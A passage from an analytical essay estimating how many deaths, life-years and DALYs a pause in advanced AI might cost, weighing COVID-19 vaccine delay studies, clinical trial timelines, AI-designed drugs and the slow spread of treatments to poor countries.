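| 2044 | 18.60 | 16.74 | 1.86 |
| 2045 | 18.60 | 18.60 | 0 |

The pause would cause 1.86 million extra deaths a year for ten years, or 18.6 million in all. If it took place in 2027, it would cause no deaths until 2035. A slower phase-in would spread the same 18.6 million deaths over more years.

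A one-year delay would cause 6.2 million deaths if advanced AI could prevent 10 percent of that year's deaths, and 62 million if it could prevent all of them. The total grows in proportion to the length of the delay, so a three-year pause would cause about 56 million deaths if 30 percent were preventable. The next section covers the evidence on how large the preventable share might be.

D should be the annual number of deaths in the years when the treatments spread, not today's number. If D rose to 75 million, the toll of a year's delay at 30 percent would be 22.5 million.

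### Why the toll could be smaller

Ordinary medical research will continue during a pause, and it may find some of the same treatments. This matters mainly for long pauses. Suppose AI would deliver a cure in 2040 and human researchers would find it by themselves in 2050. A one-year pause would still cause a full year of preventable deaths, because patients would have to wait until 2041. A 20-year pause would cause only ten years of preventable deaths, because researchers would find the cure halfway through. If the cure would prevent 30 percent of all deaths, that is 186 million deaths instead of 372 million. The tolls given earlier for bans lasting decades leave this out, so they are probably too high.

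Even a short pause would cause fewer deaths if ordinary progress came first and left fewer for AI to prevent. A one-year delay in AI may delay medical advances by less than a year if trial centers are already busy with a backlog of untested drugs, or by more than a year if investors are slow to return.

With both corrections, the formula becomes

total extra deaths = F × D × (1 − c) × r,

where c is the share of these deaths that ordinary medicine prevents first, and r is the number of years by which medicine falls behind for each year that AI does. The table applies the corrections one after the other, with c at one-third and r at one-half. These two values are only illustrations.

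| Preventable share | F × D | Ordinary medicine prevents a third of these deaths first | Medicine also falls behind by only six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.2 million | 4.1 million | 2.1 million |
| 30% | 18.6 million | 12.4 million | 6.2 million |
| 100% | 62 million | 41 million | 21 million |

The highest figure is 30 times the lowest, and nobody can yet rule out either figure. Anyone who gives a single death toll for a pause has assumed a value for each of these factors, usually without saying so. The crude method sets F and r at 1 and c at zero.

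### Deaths and years of life

Because medicine only postpones death, the loss from a delay also depends on how many years each person would have gained.

The demographer Keyfitz (1977) argued that the benefit of eliminating a cause of death depends on how long the people saved live before another cause kills them. Ending deaths from tuberculosis lengthened life appreciably, and ending deaths in childbirth lengthened it even more. Heart disease tends to kill old people, while cancer in the United States struck about ten years earlier. Keyfitz thought it too strong to conclude, as some people have, that curing cancer would hardly matter because the patients would die of something else.

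Demographers use a cause-deleted life table to estimate how much life expectancy would rise if a disease were eliminated. They set the death rate from that disease to zero at every age, leave the other rates unchanged, and recalculate life expectancy. *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001* put the gain at almost four years for heart disease and a little over three for cancer.

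These gains seem small for the country's two leading causes of death because they are averaged over everyone, including people who would never have had the disease. An American had a 31 percent chance of dying of heart disease, so a gain of almost four years for the average person means nearly 13 years for each person saved. The same calculation for cancer, with a 22 percent chance, gives about 14 or 15 years. A more recent estimate by Moore and Philipson is similar. According to ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, they calculated that ending American cancer deaths by 2030 would avert 30.7 million deaths over 35 years and save 380 million life-years, or about 12 years per death.

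The gains from eliminating a disease vary from place to place. In Liangshan, a poor prefecture in China, eliminating heart disease would have added 2.8 years to life expectancy in 2020, and eliminating cancer would have added 1.8, according to *Analysis of death causes of residents in poverty-stricken Areas in 2020*. Respiratory disease mattered almost as much as heart disease there.

*The adult mortality profile by cause of death*, a study of Latin America, describes such results as a counterfactual exercise, not a forecast. One weakness is the assumption that people saved from a disease are otherwise as healthy as anyone else their age. Many patients with heart disease also have diabetes or failing kidneys, so the tables probably overstate how much a single cure would help them.

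Curing one disease adds more years of life when other diseases can be cured too, because someone saved from a heart attack at 78 may get cancer at 82. This is why Ashwin and colleagues found a gain of 17.4 years from eliminating every aging-related disease, while eliminating either of the biggest killers alone adds only three or four. If AI produced many cures at about the same time, estimates for single diseases would understate the loss from delay.

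Slowing aging would have a similar effect, because it would lower the risk of most diseases at once. The table compares the effects of delaying three kinds of progress by one year. The figures are based on 13 years of life gained for each person saved by a cure, the 20-year postponement of aging that Kuruc and Manley consider, and Bostrom's assumption that everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old.

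| What comes a year late | People who miss out | Years each person loses | Life-years lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cures for diseases that cause 30% of deaths | 18.6 million | 13 | 240 million |
| A treatment that postpones aging by 20 years | 41 million | 20 | 830 million |
| The death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for everyone | 56 million | 1,400 | 79 billion |

Three times as many people miss out in the last row as in the first, but they lose over 300 times as many life-years. The toll of a delay in life-years therefore depends far more on the assumption about how long people would live than on the number of deaths.

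The second and third rows also assume that treatment can save people who are already close to death. A drug that only slowed further decline would do little for a dying 90-year-old. Delaying it by a year would instead shorten the lives of billions of younger people by a fraction of a year each, because they would start taking it later.

### Illness and poverty

Counts of deaths and lost life-years both leave out people who suffer without dying. To include them, health researchers often use the disability-adjusted life-year, or DALY, which is one lost year of healthy life. They add the years people lose by dying early to the years people spend ill, after multiplying each year of illness by a weight between zero (full health) and one (as bad as death). A woman who lives for ten years with a condition weighted at 0.3 and then dies 15 years early accounts for 3 + 15 = 18 DALYs.

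The QALY measures health gained instead of health lost. In an example from Kuruc and Manley, a year with chronic back pain is worth 0.9 of a healthy year, so curing someone's pain for ten years does as much good as adding one year to a healthy life. They also cite an estimate that an American who develops diabetes between the ages of 18 and 40 loses 11 QALYs on average, through both earlier death and worse health.

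The same method gives the toll of a delay in DALYs if D is the world's yearly total of DALYs and F is the share of them that AI would eliminate. That share could be quite different from the share of deaths. Good treatments for depression, arthritis and migraine would prevent few deaths but much suffering, while a drug that kept very frail people alive a little longer would prevent many deaths but little suffering.

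DALYs include a patient's illness but not the grief of her family or the years her daughter spends caring for her. Loneliness, fear and violence count only if they make people ill or kill them. The weights come from asking people to judge how bad various conditions are, and people who have never been blind may judge blindness differently from people who are. DALYs also exclude animals, whose suffering Bostrom includes among the things that continue while the world waits for superintelligence.

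One can measure poverty by counting the years that people spend below a poverty line. About 811 million people live on less than $3.00 a day, which amounts to about 811 million person-years of extreme poverty each year. If growth from AI would eventually lift a quarter of them above the line, a one-year delay would mean about 200 million more person-years of extreme poverty, spread over the time the growth takes to reach them.

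This measure is also crude. Raising someone's income from $1.00 to $2.90 a day for a year doesn't change the count, but raising it from $2.90 to $3.10 removes a whole year of poverty. The count can also rise when a child in a poor family is saved from malaria, because the child may then spend many more years in poverty. Adding these years to DALYs would count some harm twice, because poverty causes much of the illness that DALYs already include.

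### What the COVID-19 vaccines show about such estimates

The COVID-19 vaccines are a useful test of these methods because researchers have estimated both how many lives the vaccines saved and how many more an earlier start would have saved.

Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, modeled the epidemic in 185 countries and territories. From the deaths in each country, they estimated how many people each infected person would have infected if nobody had been immune. This number changed over time with lockdowns and people's behavior. They then ran the model twice with the same rates of spread, once with the vaccinations that took place and once without any, and used the difference in deaths as their estimate of the lives saved.

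"Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination" estimates from officially reported COVID-19 deaths that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths between December 2020 and December 2021. Many countries miss a large share of deaths, so the paper also uses excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year. This raises the estimate to 19.8 million of the 31.4 million deaths that would have occurred without vaccines. About four-fifths of the people saved were protected by their own vaccination, and the rest by less infection around them and less crowded hospitals.

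The weakest part of Watson and colleagues' estimate is the scenario without vaccines. They did not try to predict how governments and the public would have reacted, so their model assumes people would have behaved as they did when vaccines were available. But many countries lifted restrictions because people were vaccinated. Without vaccines, they would probably have kept more restrictions, and fewer people would have died than the 31.4 million in the model. An estimate of deaths from an AI pause has the same problem, since governments and companies might respond to a pause by spending more on ordinary medical research.

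A later study by John Ioannidis and colleagues at Stanford estimated that vaccines averted far fewer deaths, about 2.5 million, with a range of 1.4 million to 4 million, according to Scimex's *COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024*. That is about an eighth of Watson's higher figure, although it covers a much longer period.

The gap is even wider in life-years. In *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year*, Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues (2026) multiplied the deaths averted in Watson's model by the remaining life expectancy for each age and country, and got 353 million life-years, or about 18 per death. The Stanford study estimated 14.8 million, or about six per death. Benjamin's figure is probably too high, since people who died of COVID-19 were often sicker than others of their age. The two totals differ by a factor of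 24 even though billions of people have already taken the vaccines, so estimates for treatments that nobody has invented should have a much wider margin of error.

Benjamin and colleagues also calculated the benefit in QALYs and got 364 million. This is higher than their total in life-years because they assumed perfect health for everyone saved from death, then added the QALYs gained by preventing illness. A QALY total is usually lower, because few people are in perfect health. Preventing 1.5 billion infections and over 50 million hospital stays added only about 11 million QALYs, so by this measure nearly all of the benefit of the vaccines came from preventing deaths. Preventing deaths would account for a much smaller share of the benefit of treatments for chronic pain or depression.

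A dollar estimate also depends on the method used to value lives. Benjamin and colleagues valued the benefits of the vaccines at $64.3 trillion by one method and $6.43 trillion by another. The higher figure uses what people would pay to reduce their own risk of dying, adjusted for national income. A life in a country with a tenth of America's income per person therefore counts for a tenth as much as an American life. Anyone who cares equally about deaths in rich and poor countries should be wary of a delay cost expressed in dollars.

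Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, estimated how many lives would have been saved if vaccination had begun in April 2020, 100 days after scientists published the virus's genome and 232 days earlier than it really did. They estimated that 8.3 million more people would have survived to the end of 2021 if restrictions had stayed as they were, and 5.8 million more if countries had used the earlier vaccines to lift restrictions sooner. In the second case, people would also have benefited from open schools and freedom to travel, which a count of deaths doesn't include.

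Watson's figures give 31.4 million deaths in a year without vaccines, of which vaccines prevented 63 percent, or 19.8 million. For a delay of 232 days, the simpler F × D method therefore gives 12.6 million deaths, about 50 percent more than the 8.3 million in the full model. The main reason is probably that far fewer people died in 2020 than would have died in 2021 without vaccines, so vaccinating people in 2020 would have saved fewer lives than the simple method assumes. F × D is more reliable for heart disease or cancer, which kill similar numbers of people each year.

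A short delay can also cause far more deaths in an epidemic than it would with most diseases. In Rio de Janeiro, starting vaccination ten days earlier and vaccinating people about 25 percent faster could have prevented some 15,000 deaths, according to *Impacts of a delayed and slow-paced vaccination on cases and deaths*. Starting 30 days earlier could have prevented about 32,000, or 45 percent of the deaths that would otherwise have followed the start of vaccination. Preventing an infection early also prevents the infections it would have led to. Cancer doesn't spread from person to person, so delaying a cancer drug by a month causes roughly as many deaths as the drug would prevent in a month.

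## How soon AI could lower death rates through medicine

Delaying AI leads to more deaths in the years when its treatments would have been spreading, so the number of deaths depends partly on when those years would have begun. Some heads of AI companies expect cures for most major diseases within a decade, but many doctors and drug researchers say that testing the cures would take most of that time.

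### Amodei's "compressed 21st century"

In the best-known optimistic forecast, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei guesses that "powerful AI" could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years of being built. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can direct laboratory robots. Companies could run millions of copies of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

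Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools, such as CRISPR, which edits genes, or CAR-T, which reprograms immune cells to attack cancer. He thinks a shortage of talent limits how often they appear, because the same few researchers tend to make them, often in small projects that hardly anyone else believed in. Many could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that they could edit genes with it. Since many of these discoveries don't depend on one another, AI systems could pursue a large number at once, and Amodei guesses that they would make them at least ten times as often.

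Amodei is very skeptical that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because cells and animals grow at their own pace, some experiments can't begin until others have finished, and data from living bodies is messy. Laws also limit what researchers may do to patients.

One weakness of the argument is that a new tool takes years to lead to a new treatment. Scientists showed in 2012 that they could make CRISPR cut DNA wherever they chose, but regulators didn't approve a treatment that uses it until late 2023. Ten times as many tools would eventually lead to many more treatments, but perhaps not for a decade.

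Amodei's list of likely results includes treatments for nearly all natural infectious diseases, prevention of Alzheimer's, a fall of 95 percent or more in cancer deaths, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He says he didn't use a rigorous method and will probably be wrong about the details. He points out that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year. At that pace they would fall by 64 percent in 50 years, 87 percent in 100, and 95 percent in nearly 150. The fall he predicts would therefore require AI to improve on the trend as well as compress it into fewer years.

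### What AI companies and their critics said in 2026

In November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, Amodei told investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, according to *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026). This goes further than his essay, because it counts the decade from now and predicts that the diseases will disappear rather than become curable. The founders' letter to investors was more careful, and described AI as "potentially curing" such diseases. AI has made some real discoveries. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude had found a molecular machine that may be a new mechanism for editing genes.

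Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also founded Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs with AI. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion of new funding in November, he said the money would help drive its first programs "towards clinical trials." The company reports good preclinical results but has not yet given a drug to a patient.

Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, and MIT Technology Review both called Amodei's timetable impossible. The magazine's article, summarized in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), argued that a new drug typically spends seven years in human testing, which no algorithm can skip. Chris Boshoff, Pfizer's chief scientific officer, told the magazine that AI was "creeping into everything we are doing every day" but would not solve the problem in a day. Pfizer aims to double the number of promising drugs that it can successfully test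 in late-stage trials.

Amodei's deadline is very unlikely to be met for all four of the diseases he named, which are among the largest causes of death and suffering, unless trials become much faster. If treatments spent seven years in trials and one in review, all of them would have to enter trials by late 2028 to win approval by late 2036, and every patient would then have to receive them immediately. Any single disease could still meet the deadline, since seven years is the typical time in trials rather than the minimum.

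### From an idea to a treatment in wide use

Most new drugs begin with a target, usually a protein whose activity helps cause a disease. Researchers design a molecule that acts on the target and test it first in cells and animals, then in people. The table gives rough durations.

| Stage | What happens | Typical time | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Researchers choose a target and design a molecule | 2.5 to 4 years | Much of it |
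| Preclinical tests | They look for harm in cells and animals | 1 to 2 years | Some, if computer models can replace animals |
| Phase 1 | A few dozen people take the drug, to check its safety and dose | Several months to a year | Mainly planning and recruitment |
| Phase 2 | Up to a few hundred patients take it, to see whether it seems to work | Up to 2 years | Mainly planning and recruitment |
| Phase 3 | Hundreds or thousands of patients take it or a comparison treatment | 1 to 4 years | Little, if patients' outcomes take years to appear |
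| Review | Regulators examine the results | 6 months to a year | Paperwork |
| Wide use | Doctors adopt the drug and health systems pay for it | Often years | Some |

The human trials add up to about seven years partly because companies need time to recruit patients and prepare each new phase.

Only about 10 percent of drugs that enter human trials succeed, while about 58 percent of phase 3 trials do, according to Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026). These figures imply that about one drug in six gets through phases 1 and 2.

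The clearest time savings so far are in drug discovery. Insilico Medicine, which designs drugs with generative AI, has cut the average time from starting a project to choosing a molecule for trials to 13 months, according to *AI Meets IPF*, an account by its own researchers. The researchers put the industry average at 2.5 to 4 years. If preclinical tests and review take a year each and trials take seven, a drug normally takes 11.5 to 13 years to develop, and Insilico's method would save between an eighth and a quarter of that.

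AI can also save time on documents. Anthropic told investors that its systems can write clinical trial reports in minutes instead of months, and Pfizer uses AI to summarize thousands of safety reports. Faster paperwork helps, but it doesn't change how long doctors must follow the patients in a trial.

AI may do more good by raising the share of drugs that succeed in trials. If that share rose from 10 to 20 percent, companies would get twice as many treatments from the same number of trials. Each treatment would still take as long to develop, so death rates would start to fall at about the same time but then fall faster.

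### Whether better drugs would need shorter trials

Amodei thinks trials are slow mostly because today's drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it does more good than harm. A drug that works very well should need a much smaller study. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 received approval in nine months, and Amodei argues that two months would have been enough. In an interview early in 2026, he speculated that trials of AI-designed drugs might take one year.

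The statistics support him up to a point. Suppose a trial gives a drug to half its patients and a placebo to the rest, and h is the death rate with the drug divided by the death rate without it. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference, researchers need to observe roughly

42/(ln h)² deaths.

| Fall in the death rate | Deaths the trial must record |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3,800 |
| 20% | 840 |
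| 50% | 87 |

To show that a drug works, a trial of one that halves the death rate needs only about a tenth as many deaths as a trial of one that lowers it by a fifth. If a cancer kills half of patients within a year without the first drug, a trial of that drug in about 220 people would record 87 deaths in the first year.

Trials take much longer when the disease is slow. Teslo, who campaigns for faster trials, objects that Amodei confuses how likely a drug is to succeed with how long it takes to find out. Her best example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Researchers can test osteoporosis drugs unusually well on rats, and 84 percent of phase 3 trials succeed. But researchers must wait for patients to break bones, and even people at high risk seldom break one in a given year. The trials typically enroll 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years, and cost between $500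 million and $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

AI's medical benefits would probably arrive unevenly, because companies prefer diseases in which they can quickly learn whether a treatment works. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research which found that blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private investment than solid tumors. The FDA usually accepts an early sign of benefit for blood cancers, but does so only about half the time for solid tumors. Treatments for deadly cancers might therefore arrive years before treatments for heart disease or dementia, which develop slowly and kill far more people than blood cancers do.

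A shortage of human data could also hold back drug design. Most AI systems for drug development learn from data on cells and animals, which are imperfect guides to what happens in people. Better data has to come from trials, so AI can't become nearly certain that a drug will work without many of them. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* makes a similar argument in response to Amodei, that biology lacks the datasets and tools AI would need to reach its potential. He would reply that powerful AI would build better tools and direct the experiments itself. That would help most with laboratory work and least with phase 3 trials.

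### AI-designed drugs in trials

Rentosertib, developed by Insilico, is the most advanced drug for which generative AI helped choose both the target and the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an incurable scarring of the lungs that affects about 5 million people worldwide, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025), a statement from PUMCH, the hospital that led the drug's trial.

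According to BiopharmaTrend, that trial was a phase 2a study of 71 patients at 22 sites in China. The researchers randomly assigned patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could force an average of 98 milliliters more air out of their lungs than at the start, while those on the placebo could force out 20 milliliters less. Higher doses worked better, which is some evidence that the effect was real.

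The result is encouraging because the disease normally makes lung capacity decline. But each group had only about 18 patients, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether rentosertib helps patients live longer. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received the drug in a phase 3 trial. If that trial and the regulatory review take the usual time, the drug is unlikely to reach patients outside trials before about 2029.

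Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is further along. Its developers found the molecule with software that combines physics simulations with machine learning, so whether it counts as an AI-designed drug depends on the definition. In a phase 3 trial, 36.5 percent of patients who took zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9 percent of those who took an existing drug, deucravacitinib, according to Stein Gold (2026), who led the trial, in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*. The Japanese company Takeda has tested zasocitinib on nearly 3,000 patients, and the FDA is expected to decide in mid-March 2027 whether to approve it, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

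This is good evidence that computers can help design a better molecule, but weaker evidence about curing the main causes of death, because both pills act on the same protein, which researchers already knew was involved in psoriasis. The trial measured clear skin, and psoriasis is rarely fatal. Zasocitinib may therefore reduce DALYs by relieving a lot of discomfort while barely changing the number of deaths.

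### Screening and diagnosis

AI that reads scans or suggests diagnoses could help patients sooner than a new drug could, because doctors can use it with existing treatments.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) gives the full results of a randomized trial of AI-supported breast screening in about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5 percent of breast cancers at screening and raised no more false alarms than pairs of radiologists without AI, who detected 73.8 percent. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44 percent.

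Finding more tumors doesn't necessarily save lives, since some would never have become dangerous. The number of cancers that doctors diagnose between screenings is a better indication, because these are often fast-growing tumors that the last scan missed. The AI group had 12 percent fewer of them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, and doing so would take many more years because most patients survive a long time.

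*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) compares the company's MAI-DxO system with generalist physicians on simulated cases, which both worked through by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system found the right diagnosis 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80 percent and 47 percent.

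These are large differences, but the study measured correct answers rather than patients' health. A correct diagnosis saves a life only if a treatment exists and the doctor would otherwise have missed the problem until too late. Tools that did well in tests, such as Epic's sepsis alarm, have disappointed hospitals before. The next step should be a trial that gives the system to some emergency departments and not others and compares how many patients are alive a month later. Many emergencies kill quickly, so such a trial might show within a year or two whether the system reduces deaths, much sooner than a trial of a drug for a slow disease could.

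### Slowing aging

The 150-year lifespan Amodei envisions would require more than curing diseases. Ashwin and colleagues found that eliminating every aging-related disease would raise life expectancy only to a little over 90. Amodei argues that doubling the human lifespan would continue a trend, since life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 during the 20th century. But most of that gain came from preventing child deaths, as he admits, and hardly any came from slowing aging.

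Some drugs have lengthened the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent, and some turtles live for 200 years, so biology doesn't impose one fixed limit on all animals. But rats live only about three years, and a drug that delays their death by months may do much less for humans, who already live for about 80 years. No trial has yet shown that any drug can lengthen human lives by slowing aging.

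It would be hard to prove that a drug lowers death rates by slowing aging. An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. If a drug slowed aging by a fifth, the death rate among people who took it would be only about 8 percent lower after five years and 16 percent lower after ten. About 2 percent of 70-year-olds in rich countries die each year. By the formula above, a five-year trial of such a drug in people of that age would have to record around 20,000 deaths, which would require well over 100,000 participants. A smaller trial would have to last much longer, and so would a trial in younger people. Teslo thinks that testing an effect on mortality would mean following large numbers of people for decades, and that this has put off investors.

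Reversing aging would be much easier to detect than slowing it. If a treatment immediately gave 70-year-olds the death rate of 60-year-olds, which is the kind of treatment Bostrom's models assume, their risk of dying would fall by 58 percent. A trial of 3,000 people could detect that within about a year and a half, though researchers would need longer to find out whether the benefit lasted or the treatment caused harm later. The claim that aging trials must take decades therefore applies only to drugs that slow decline, although those seem more likely to come first.

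Amodei's solution is a reliable biomarker of aging, which researchers could measure in the blood, for example, to see within months whether a drug was working. The biomarker would have to remain accurate even when companies were designing drugs to improve it, because a drug might change the measurement without changing how long people live. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that people whose measurement improved lived longer, which means waiting for deaths at least once. AI could speed this up by searching the records of people whom researchers have followed for decades, but those records contain few people who took a drug that slowed aging.

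### Proposals for faster trials

Despite their dispute, Amodei and Teslo both expect AI to help develop new drugs, and both see a risk of delays in getting them to patients. Amodei told Patel that AI would discover drugs so quickly that the approval pipeline "will get jammed up," and that the FDA should move faster when a drug is clearly safe and effective. Teslo is optimistic that AI will design better drugs, but thinks they would reach patients slowly without reform.

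One of her proposals is to use more surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that predict how patients will do later. A trial of an osteoporosis drug could measure patients' bone density instead of waiting for fractures. Researchers spent 12 years trying to get bone density accepted as a surrogate. Teslo blames scattered data, poor funding and a slow official process, and doesn't think better science would have made much difference. AI might find promising surrogates sooner, but companies would still have to share their data and regulators would have to agree.

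Surrogates can also mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. When researchers finally counted deaths in a trial, more people had died on the drugs than on the placebo. A faster system that approved many harmful drugs could lose some of the lives it was meant to save. Regulators can reduce this danger by approving a drug on a surrogate and requiring the company to keep counting deaths afterward.

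Teslo also wants the United States to copy Australia's rules for early trials. In Australia, an ethics committee reviews most of these trials, and researchers only have to notify the national regulator, which can inspect or stop a trial. In the United States, both an ethics board and the FDA review a phase 1 trial before it starts. People in the industry told Teslo that Australian sites can start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast. This evidence is informal and concerns the shortest phase of testing, but more early trials would also give AI the human data it lacks.

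These reforms would save lives whether or not governments paused AI, and a pause would leave time to make them. They would also make a pause more harmful, because a drug that AI discovers a year late would reach patients nearly a year late if trials are quick, rather than perhaps only a few months late if trials are slow and overloaded.

### What a medical lag does to Bostrom's model

Bostrom doubts that systems just short of AGI would lower death rates quickly. He thinks that if death rates changed sharply around that time, they would more likely rise than fall. But his main models assume that death rates fall to their new level as soon as someone successfully launches superintelligence.

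One can add a lag of L years between a successful launch and the fall in the death rate. In the basic model, the value of a successful launch is 1/m₁, or 1,400 years. With a lag it becomes

(1 − e^(−m₀L))/m₀ + e^(−m₀L) × 1/m₁

With a ten-year lag between launch and cures, this is about 1,100 years. In Bostrom's example of a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the lag lengthens the best wait from eight months to nine. The lag hardly matters because launching a year later still delays the cures by a year, and those who live to see them still gain centuries.

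A lag between the launch of advanced AI and its medical benefits matters much more to people who care less about the distant future. If they discount future years at 3 percent, a ten-year lag lengthens the best wait before launch in the same example from 2.6 years to 5.9, because they would be risking their lives on launch day for benefits that begin a decade later. Very old people have a similar reason for caution even without discounting, since an 85-year-old would probably die before she could use treatments that took ten years to arrive.

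## Whether the gains would reach the world's poorest people in time

New medicines usually reach rich countries first. If poor people would get AI's benefits late or never, regardless of what anyone did about frontier systems, delaying AI by a year would harm them less than the worldwide totals suggest. They might still bear the full risk of a failed AI launch.

### What people die of in poor countries

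Seven of the ten leading causes of death in low-income countries in 2023 were communicable diseases, compared with one in high-income countries, according to WHO's *The top 10 causes of death* (2026). This category includes deaths linked to childbirth and poor nutrition. Pneumonia and similar lung infections are the biggest killer in low-income countries, causing more than 350,000 deaths a year, a number that has hardly fallen since 2000. Diarrhea ranks fifth, although doctors have known for half a century how to treat it with rehydration salts, which cost well under a dollar a packet.

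The gap is clearest among children. Infections cause 54 percent of deaths under age five in sub-Saharan Africa but only 9 percent in Europe and Northern America, according to WHO. Most of the remedies, such as vaccines, antibiotics and trained midwives, are old and cheap. Every dollar spent on child survival can return up to $20 in social and economic benefits, but funding for these programs is shrinking. Health Policy Watch's *Progress reducing early childhood mortality has slowed sharply since 2015* notes that the latest estimates of child deaths don't reflect the sharp cuts in health aid in 2025.

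New inventions would still help, even though the main obstacles are money and delivery. Malaria kills more young children after the first month of life than any other disease, and UN News (2026) lists drug resistance and invasive mosquitoes among the difficulties in fighting it. Scientists created the first malaria vaccine in 1987, but WHO didn't recommend it for wide use until 2021. In the vaccine's pilot program, deaths among eligible children fell by 13 percent. If AI had shortened those 34 years, many African children would have lived.

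Better care would also help where clinics already exist. In low- and middle-income countries, 60 percent of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had already reached the health system, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). An AI system that helped health workers make fewer mistakes might save some of these patients without any new drug.

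The diseases of rich countries are also becoming more common in poorer ones. In lower-middle-income countries such as India, the three leading causes of death are now heart disease, stroke and chronic lung disease, and deaths from each have roughly doubled since 2000. People there would benefit from many of the same cures as Americans, if they could get them.

### How long earlier inventions took to arrive

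Effective combinations of HIV drugs came into use in rich countries in 1996, and American deaths from AIDS fell by almost half the following year. The drugs cost over $10,000 per patient per year, far more than African governments could pay. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a generic version for $350 a year. Donors set up the Global Fund in 2002 and the American program PEPFAR in 2003, and these went on to pay for treatment on a large scale. But in 2003 only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were taking the drugs, when millions needed them. South Africa's government delayed treatment further by questioning whether HIV causes AIDS. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard later estimated that its failure to provide treatment led to more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005.

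American children could get the vaccine against pneumococcus, a major cause of pneumonia, from 2000. Rwanda and the Gambia became the first countries to introduce it with support from Gavi, the international vaccine fund, about nine years later, in 2009. The original vaccine was expensive and missed some strains common in Africa. Donors then promised $1.5 billion to manufacturers that would supply improved versions at no more than $3.50 a dose. An improved vaccine won American approval in early 2010, and Nicaragua was using it by the end of that year.

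Mobile phones spread with little aid. In 2000, rich countries had about 50 mobile subscriptions per 100 people, while sub-Saharan Africa had fewer than two. The region reached the rich countries' 2000 level about a decade later. Building towers cost less than laying telephone wires, and companies could make money from customers who bought a few cents of airtime at a time. The phones then carried other services, such as M-Pesa, a way of sending money by phone that began in Kenya in 2007. The economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated that M-Pesa lifted 194,000 Kenyan households out of poverty.

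A long lag before treatments reach poor patients, like the lag from clinical trials, doesn't by itself make delay harmless, because a treatment invented a year later would still reach those patients a year later. Delay does less harm only when something other than the date of invention determines when the treatment reaches them.

Inventing the HIV drugs in 1997 instead of 1996 might have made little difference to African patients, because they were waiting for lower prices and foreign money. In that case, r in the formula for deaths from delay (the number of years by which medicine falls behind for each year that AI does) would have been close to zero in Africa. By contrast, donors had already committed money for the improved pneumococcal vaccine, so another year of development would have delayed protection for poor children by nearly a full year.

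The better the world gets at delivering medicine to poor people, the more a pause in AI would harm them. Delivery has shown recent signs of improvement. The FDA approved lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV, in June 2025, and the first shipments reached Eswatini and Zambia that November. But the funds that made these shipments possible depend on donors who have been cutting back.

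A lag also affects whom the treatments could save. If AI-designed treatments took ten years to pass through trials and another 15 to reach Chad, none of the children under five they could save there would have been born yet today. Bostrom's models don't include those children.

### Who uses AI so far

AI has spread faster than phones did, but unevenly. Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people who use generative AI in the "Global North" (roughly, the rich countries) and the "Global South." The first row of the table comes from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), the second from a later update, Microsoft (2026), and the third from IT之家's *微软报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's September figures.

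| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points |

The gap in use between the North and the South is growing in percentage points, but the ratio has stayed at about 1.8. If the South kept adding 0.8 points a quarter, it would reach the North's present level in about four years, less than half the lag for mobile phones.

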